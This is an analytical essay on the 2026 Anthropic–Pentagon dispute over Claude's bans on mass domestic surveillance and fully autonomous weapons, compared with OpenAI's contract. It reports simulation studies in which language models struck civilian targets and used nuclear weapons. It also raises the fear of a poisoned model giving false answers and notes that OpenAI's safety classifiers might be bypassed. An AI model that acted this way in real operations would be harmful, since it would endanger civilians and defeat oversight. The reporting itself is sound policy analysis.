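Another objection is that Congress has known about the data purchases for years, and they remain legal by Amodei's own account. He cites bipartisan opposition to them in support of his position and treats their legality as the law lagging behind technology. It could also be seen as a political outcome that a company should not overrule. The best reply is probably that Anthropic's refusal only withholds one company's help and doesn't stop the government from buying or analysing anything. That reply was weaker in early 2026, when the Pentagon had no other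 frontier model on its classified networks, than it is now that the department has replaced Claude.

### The people outside the limit

The ban covers only surveillance of Americans, so under Anthropic's terms the military could apparently use Claude to analyse the communications of an entire foreign city, provided the work was lawful foreign intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Amodei argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, a category that doesn't depend on the victim's nationality.

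The usual defence of the distinction is that governments have far more power over their own residents. They can arrest residents, deport some of them, and use surveillance to stay in office. Amodei's concern that governments might "seize power or repress their own people" fits this defence. The defence is much less reassuring for people in a country that US forces are attacking, where surveillance can determine whom those forces kill.

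The limit may also protect Americans less than it appears. Americans' data constantly travels through other countries, where the NSA collects a great deal. ACLU and CDT cite 2013 news reports that the agency was gathering nearly 5 billion phone location records a day worldwide, some of them about Americans. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models for foreign intelligence erodes the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties. Even ACLU and CDT write that Anthropic's reported acceptance of FISA material "invites important questions" about where it drew the line, though they see this as a reason for clearer limits on AI.

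### Venezuela and Iran

No public evidence links either 2026 operation to mass domestic surveillance. Both targeted foreign countries, and the press reports about Claude's role concern military operations abroad. Intelligence gathered for them may well have included some Americans' messages, but Anthropic was not trying to prohibit that kind of incidental collection.

Amodei said on 27 February that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody using Claude in the field had run into either red line. His statement is some evidence about Venezuela, though limited because Anthropic could see little of how Claude was used. It provides almost no evidence about Iran, because the strikes there began the next day. Breaching the surveillance limit would have required a use quite different from those reported, such as running bulk data on Iranian Americans through Claude to look for people sympathetic to Tehran.

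## The limit on fully autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon both selects and attacks targets with no human decision. A homing missile steers itself but is not fully autonomous, because a pilot has already picked the aircraft it chases. Software that finds tanks in satellite images may do much of the selecting, but it is not a fully autonomous weapon either, because it cannot fire.

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses similar definitions. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still track and prioritize those targets and time its own shots.

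Weapons that choose their own targets are older than language models. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U, an attack drone that appeared in 2025, can use AI to pick and hit targets without a radio link. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The same aircraft could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owner runs it. Anthropic's limit determines only whether Claude can run such weapons, not whether the United States can have them.

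### From a summary to a strike

The table uses the invented example of a unit hunting for mobile missile launchers. In each row, Claude takes over one more step of the work.

| What Claude does | What people still decide | Does it cross Anthropic's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises intercepted messages about the launchers | What the messages mean and what to do about them | No |
| Proposes one vehicle as a target | Whether it is a launcher and whether to attack it | No |
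| Ranks forty proposed targets | Which to attack, and in what order | No |
| Recommends a missile for each target | Whether to accept the choice and attack | No |
| Launches and guides a missile after an officer approves the target | Whether to attack | No, though another term might forbid it |
| Picks a vehicle and fires at it | Only when and where to switch the system on | Yes |

Every task down to the choice of missile is decision support. Proposing a vehicle as a target is also target identification, which sounds close to selecting a target, but an officer can still reject the proposal. The Maven Smart System can help with all of these tasks, though it isn't clear how many of them Claude performed.

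A weapon that fires after a person approves the target is partially autonomous. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, worked roughly this way. Operators chose groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and strike even if they lost the signal.

### Where the wording leaves doubt

Amodei wrote of weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely". That wording might not cover a weapon that chooses its targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, since a person is still involved. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and counts it as autonomous. Being able to stop the weapon is little use if the missile lands before the supervisor can react, but Amodei didn't mention reaction time in his statement.

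The opposite problem arises when a person formally approves every target but hardly looks at them. An officer who accepts 200 of Claude's proposals in ten minutes has three seconds for each. A human has still formally made 200 decisions, so the limit probably does not cover this use.

It can also be unclear who selected the targets when they are part of a group. Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not a whole model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected them.

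In another possible case, Claude selects a target and automatically passes it to a separate drone, which fires. Amodei's definition seems to cover this, because the two systems together involve no human decision. The Pentagon's directive fits it less well, because it covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much more targeting software under the rules for weapons.

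### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of the Pentagon's directive is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon introduced the phrase in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in January 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been a key part of the American position in UN talks.

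The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the 2023 revision as a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity.

The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe military practice, but it is stricter than the directive's text.

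The procedure works like this:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that it will stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.
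2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
3. Before the military puts it into service, a second review takes place, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. This time the reviewers look for proof that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must also have completed a legal review.

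Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber operations.

The Pentagon regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He had reason to say this, because some leaders in the department had taken the review process for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare.

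Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the process is. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security found no reports that the US military fields offensive fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

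The 2023 version was in force when US forces raided Caracas and when the strikes on Iran began. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it does not set out new wording.

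The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, though it may have issued one without releasing it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from causing friendly fire. He also warned that enemies might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident that makes the United States lose access to foreign bases. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first. He still wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

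Congress began work on that the same month. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and let operators step in. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it would not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the department.

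### Anthropic's argument

Amodei gave his reasons in a few sentences of his statement of 26 February. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI models make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can reliably predict.
2. In a fully autonomous weapon, nobody checks the choice of target before the attack, so a mistake about the target leads directly to a strike.
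3. Such a strike can kill civilians or American troops, and nobody can undo it.
4. It is therefore too early to put these models in charge of such weapons, and Anthropic should not supply one for the purpose.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly that they are not reliable enough. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic has no moral objection to the weapons themselves. Amodei did not say, as many campaigners against autonomous weapons do, that a machine must never decide to kill.

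He also argued that without oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". This objection goes a little beyond error rates, because a weapon could hit exactly what its orders describe and still lack a soldier's sense that something about the orders is wrong. It is also a temporary objection, since he said only that the guardrails don't exist now.

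The first premise is hard to dispute, and Anthropic concedes it in its complaint. The problem gets worse at scale, since a model that identified targets correctly 99% of the time would still choose ten wrong ones in a thousand. Its mistakes might also cluster more than those of tired soldiers, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A decoy that fools one drone may fool every other drone running the same model.

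The step to the conclusion is less secure, because people make deadly mistakes too. It depends on whether a weapon run by Claude would make more or worse mistakes than the soldiers and older weapons it replaced. Amodei did not say what error rate he would accept, and he made no comparison with human performance. His conclusion is still reasonable for early 2026, since nobody had published evidence that a language model could safely select targets alone, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove the human check. But the argument will need revisiting as the models improve.

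### Language models in simulated wars

Evidence from real operations is secret, so researchers have turned to simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Toby Drinkall, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian targets, which the laws of war protect, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini about 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

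In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose to give in, even when losing.

Drinkall's experiment is closer to Amodei's concern because it deals with the choice of targets. It supports his point about judgement more than his point about error, since the models knew from the text what they were attacking and did not have to identify it from unclear sensor images. Payne's games provide little evidence about whether Claude can tell a launcher from a lorry, but they suggest that a model which behaves well in office work can behave quite differently when it plays a commander.

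Neither experiment shows how often Claude would err in a real weapon. The researchers used general-purpose models in text-based games, where nobody dies and a model may treat the events as fiction. A military system would have narrower instructions and more testing. Human players might also have done badly in the same games. Still, the results make it harder to argue that ordinary safety training is enough to prepare a commercial model for this work.

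### Who should judge whether a weapon is reliable

Unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon has test ranges, weapons engineers and secret intelligence about its enemies. The department also has a legal duty to obey the laws of war, and a directive already requires realistic testing. On this view, Anthropic should report Claude's weaknesses and let the department decide whether a particular weapon is good enough.

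Anthropic can answer that it knows better than any customer how its model fails, and that a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon's safeguards could also weaken, and a ban in a contract would still hold. Pentagon officials can rewrite the directive or waive its reviews, and the department's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

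That is a good case for some outside check, but not necessarily for a total ban. The two sides could have agreed on a test that set a maximum error rate under given conditions, against an enemy using decoys. Neither has published such a standard. The White House order defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The joint research that Anthropic proposed might have produced one.

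### What happens if rivals build them anyway

One objection to the limit is that a country that insists on human approval could lose to a faster enemy. Russia already appears to have a drone that selects its own targets. The objection is strongest where enemies jam radio links, because a drone that needs permission to fire cannot fire once it loses contact with its operator.

The Pentagon clearly feels this pressure. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Many of its drones may have human operators, so the command does not prove that the Pentagon plans to field fully autonomous weapons.

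Amodei accepts much of this argument, which is presumably why he did not rule out future systems. He replies that an unreliable weapon endangers the side that uses it. That is persuasive for a drone that might attack friendly troops, but less so when waiting for a human is likely to get people killed, as when dozens of missiles are heading for a ship. The Pentagon treats supervised defences against such attacks more leniently than other autonomous weapons, but Amodei's statement has no such exception. This may matter little in practice, because these defences need split-second reactions and a large language model would be an odd choice to run them.

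### The lethal uses it leaves alone

Many critics of military AI would object that the limit forbids too little. It allows Claude to help find people, rank them as targets and recommend which bomb to use, as long as a person gives the order, so a campaign that killed thousands could fully comply with it.

Amodei supports the armed forces and wants democracies to have better weapons than their enemies, so it makes sense for him to forbid only what he thinks the technology can't yet do safely. Anthropic never presented the limit as a way to reduce killing in war.

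His reasoning may also count against some uses he accepts. If Claude makes unpredictable errors, it makes them when it ranks targets as well as when it fires. Under his argument, ranking is acceptable because a person can catch an error before a strike. That works when analysts have time to check a proposal against other intelligence, but the protection is much weaker when they are working through hundreds of proposals a day, or when the records they would check are wrong, as they reportedly were before a US strike hit a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's published wording requires a human decision but sets no minimum for the time or information behind it.

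## The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon demanded a contract term that would have removed both limits. It would have allowed the department "all lawful uses" of Claude, including those Anthropic forbids, and each limit plausibly rules out some lawful uses.

If a Pentagon agency bought a year of phone location records for everyone in Phoenix, the government terms would bar it from using Claude to work out who attends which churches, clinics and political meetings, because that would be mass domestic surveillance. Under "all lawful uses", the agency could probably go ahead until Congress or a court stopped it, since several parts of the Pentagon already buy data about Americans and defend the practice as lawful.

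Or suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches a desert for missile launchers, with Claude choosing targets and firing without human approval. Anthropic's government terms ban that too. Directive 3000.09 allows such a weapon after senior officials review it, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without Congress. If the rules loosened, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term would allow more uses of Claude, but Anthropic's ban would still apply.

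### From GenAI.mil to Hegseth's memorandum

The demand arose from plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. When talks began in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. It wanted a new clause that would let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The dispute began before the Venezuela raid, but the raid made it worse.

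Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, argued about this by email and exchanged draft contract language.

On 9 January, six days after the raid, Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by about 8 July. The department was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make a model reliably do what people intend. Amodei makes nearly the opposite judgement in his case against fully autonomous weapons.

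The memorandum presumably left Michael little room to compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would have gone against a written order from his boss. GenAI.mil was also meant to give AI to three million civilian and military staff at every classification level, so an exception would have covered far more than a few specialist teams.

Amodei set out his proposed guardrails in detail on 15 January. He told Michael they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", The Next Web reports, and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

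The argument was also becoming public. In a January speech, Hegseth promised that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In February the department announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, while the disagreement delayed Claude's addition, according to DefenseScoop.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But she said he added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

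Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's affiliates, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

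Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The Pentagon could not both remove Claude from its systems and force Anthropic to keep it there. But a supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, and Michael feared that Anthropic was.

The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language the night before the 26th. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons, and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the draft contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei objected to the phrase "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate",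 among others.

Even as Michael described it, the offer would have added little protection. Acknowledging the laws adds almost nothing to a contract that already allows only lawful uses. A commitment to follow the weapons policies would have added a little more, because policies are not laws, but the Pentagon could still have changed those policies.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor and that Claude would stay available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as a transition took.

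### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies "like the Department of War" would get a "Six Month phase out period". He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

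A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The orders came close to carrying out both threats, because they expelled Anthropic as a danger but required it to keep supplying the military in the meantime. Michael had explained why the day before, when he told CBS News that nobody would remove software the department was using until it had an alternative. Anthropic challenged the orders in court.

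The negotiations continued for several days. Hegseth's formal designation was dated 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By then, the two sides may have been closer on the wording than their public statements suggested.

### The case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the laws and can remove the officials who decide when to use force, but they don't elect Anthropic's chief executive. Michael said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply". On this view, a company that adds its own prohibitions makes policy without going through any of those steps.

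Someone who agrees with both red lines can still accept this argument. If Anthropic may keep its model out of autonomous weapons, a company that opposes defending Taiwan may stop the military from using its model to plan that defense. Such a company's opinion matters more as the military relies more on AI.

A contractual limit can also get in the way during an operation, even if the supplier never tries to interfere. A Pentagon official said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). An officer with ten minutes to plan a strike can't easily settle whether software that searches for scattered tanks has "selected" them. A careful officer will ask a lawyer, who may have to ask the supplier what the term means. The supplier then has some influence over the operation. This is the best reason to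 call Anthropic's limits a "veto", if that word is fair.

The department also needs suppliers it can depend on. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports that Michael said he was alarmed to learn, after the Maduro raid, that Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's role. He wondered what would happen in the next fight if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left troops at risk. He said that when he took this to Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they relied on one company. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it gave the military false answers or ignored instructions.

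These arguments are serious, but not all of them support the "all lawful uses" term the Pentagon wanted. A contract term doesn't change a model's training or safeguards, which are what cause it to refuse requests. The remedy for depending on one supplier is to add another, as Michael concluded when he said "I need redundancy".

The democratic argument is also weaker for weapons than for surveillance. Michael objected to a company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Congress did not pass the main rule on autonomous weapons, which is a Pentagon directive, so the choice there was between a department's policy and a company's. The department has a much stronger claim to decide what the military does, though that doesn't oblige a company to help.

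The Pentagon also struggled to explain why it would not put the two bans in writing. Michael told CBS News that law and policy already barred both uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He then said the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and would never promise a company in writing that it would be unable to defend itself. If existing rules reliably barred both uses, a written ban would add little restriction. His second answer makes more sense if the department wanted to keep fully autonomous weapons available for the future. A military could reasonably want that, but it would mean the two sides disagreed about the weapons themselves as well as about who should decide.

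### Whether Anthropic wanted to approve operations

In his memo of 2 March, Michael made the more serious accusation that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Unlike a fixed contract limit, such a role would have let the company decide during a battle whether the military could use Claude.

Michael explained the accusation in a court declaration on 24 March. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the red lines.

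A month earlier, Albergotti had described what appears to be the same exchange. Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Amodei repeated on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

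The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. It noted that Michael's own explanation of the "approval role" amounted to Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to that policy. Heck, who was at the February meeting, also denied in a sworn declaration that the company had sought authority to approve operations, AIChief reports.

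Both accounts of the December meeting could be partly true. Amodei may have meant that the Pentagon could ask for an exception in an unforeseen emergency, which would have loosened the ban. Michael, thinking of missiles minutes from impact, may have thought Anthropic was reserving the right to refuse. If Amodei did suggest a phone call, it was a poor answer to that scenario, because nobody would have time to make one.

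Still, the contract drafts are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than a disputed remark. If they exempted missile defence, as the company says, the Pentagon would not have needed to call anyone in Michael's scenario. The exemption would also have covered a case that Amodei's public statement left out. Michael apparently objected to treating missile defence separately, since he told Amodei there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

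### The case for a supplier's refusal

Amodei answered the charge of a veto by saying that Anthropic is a private company. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," he said on 27 February, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said the Pentagon could hire someone else if it disliked the terms, and that he would have disagreed with that decision but respected it. He called the orders punitive because they went much further than ending a contract.

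The interviewer pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that a general has a good idea of how an aircraft works, but AI is new and changing extremely fast. He said the computing power that goes into models doubles every four months. He added that Anthropic is a good judge of what Claude can and cannot do reliably.

That reply works better for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer that knows its product fails unpredictably has a reason to keep it out of weapons. But Amodei's main objection to mass domestic surveillance is that it is wrong, and knowing how a model fails gives Anthropic no special authority on that moral question. For surveillance, he has to rely on the company's right to refuse work it finds objectionable.

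He also said that Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted, and that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use case by case. The percentages are his own estimate, and they don't measure importance, because a rare use could matter a great deal in a war.

The weakest part of the case in February 2026 was the suggestion that the Pentagon could go elsewhere, since it had no replacement ready. Amodei said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or more. But Anthropic had offered to keep Claude running during the change, and the Pentagon had moved most of the work to other models by September. That offer, and the fact that Anthropic's power to obstruct was temporary, answer most of the charge.

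### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but still announced three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main contract clauses, so readers can compare them with the red lines.

OpenAI's contract restricts the use of its system in weapons much less than Anthropic wanted. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which mostly binds the Pentagon to its own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause does not rule out the desert drone in the earlier example.

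OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they exist today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) highlights the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which contains no date. The clause on human control contains no date either. The contract does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the published wording supports it better for testing than for human control. This matters because Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June.

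The original surveillance clause was weak too. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, and did not mention purchased data. OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March after a public backlash, which The Decoder said had helped push Claude's app above ChatGPT in the App Store. The new text forbids the Pentagon from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban expressly covers deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI had posted no further amendment by July.

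The amended clause is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's limit. It omits the word "mass", so it appears to cover the deliberate tracking of a single American. It also addresses the commercial data that Anthropic and the Pentagon had reportedly disagreed about. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for accidental collection, and a lawyer could use the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", to argue for a narrower reading.

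| Use of the model | Anthropic's government terms | "All lawful uses" alone | OpenAI's contract after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile everyone in an American city from purchased phone records | Barred | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Deliberately track one American through purchased records | Unclear | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Choose targets and fire with no human decision, in a weapon approved under the directive | Barred | Allowed | Apparently allowed by the text, but OpenAI says its technical setup prevents it |
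| Rank foreign targets for an officer to approve | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI relies on its technical setup to fill the gap on weapons. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It also runs its own "safety stack", software that includes classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a cloud model could still choose a target and send the order to a drone that stayed connected. The classifiers might catch this, but outsiders can't check whether they would.

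In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer, but some OpenAI staff also had doubts about the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on 7 March, writing that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic, whose limits were only contractual. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, so its software might block a request during an operation, which is close to what Michael had said he feared.

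On 26 February, Michael told CBS News that a written ban on mass surveillance was unnecessary. On 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk by insisting on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The same day, OpenAI announced a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, which the Pentagon considers lawful to buy.

Officials may have accepted OpenAI's original clauses because most of them repeat the government's own rules, so accepting them did not let a vendor write policy. That does not explain the amendment. The Pentagon also needed a replacement quickly after expelling its only supplier, which would have improved OpenAI's bargaining position. In his memo, Amodei said Anthropic had fallen out of favour for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It had asked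 the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle the dispute with Anthropic.

### Google and xAI

SecurityWeek reported Michael as saying that Google and xAI had also agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though some of the companies still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. A Pentagon official told Albergotti on 24 February that xAI's model, Grok, was already "on board" for classified settings. According to Ma, xAI had joined the classified effort by 7 March, while the Pentagon was still trying to get Google's models approved for it.

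These accounts do not include the contract language, so they don't show whether either company obtained written limits like OpenAI's. Michael said he wanted to give all the companies "the same exact terms" and that he was "not biased". The Next Web, citing the Guardian and ProPublica, reports that his financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI.

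## Claude in the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife from a bunker there. Two days later, Maduro made his first court appearance in Manhattan, on charges that include narcoterrorism. Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, said in September that special forces had caught Maduro within four minutes of landing. Ellis credited a "flawless intelligence picture" built on cyber operations, as Matishak (2026) reported in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*.

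Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* reports that no Americans died, and that Cuba and Venezuela both said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did. An official said seven US service members were injured, according to a headline in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. None of these counts links a death to anything Claude did.

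### What the February reports said about Claude

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 13 February, in a report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. An unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter" told the Journal that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Journal did not report what Claude's task was. It said that AI tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones, but it was describing the technology in general. The Pentagon declined to comment, Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

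Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the active operation, not only to prepare for it. But Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role or whether this use was connected to Palantir.

Four days after the Journal's story, a report on the news site Semafor supported the Palantir link. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring Maduro's seizure. He explained that Claude was available for classified work through Palantir's AI Platform and Amazon's Top Secret cloud, but did not say who had told him about the screens.

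Albergotti's detail suggests that "during the operation" means something milder than Claude guiding the attack. The phrase would also cover an official asking Claude to summarise incoming reports while watching the raid. Axios noted that the military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, which makes similar work in January plausible but isn't evidence of what Claude did that night.

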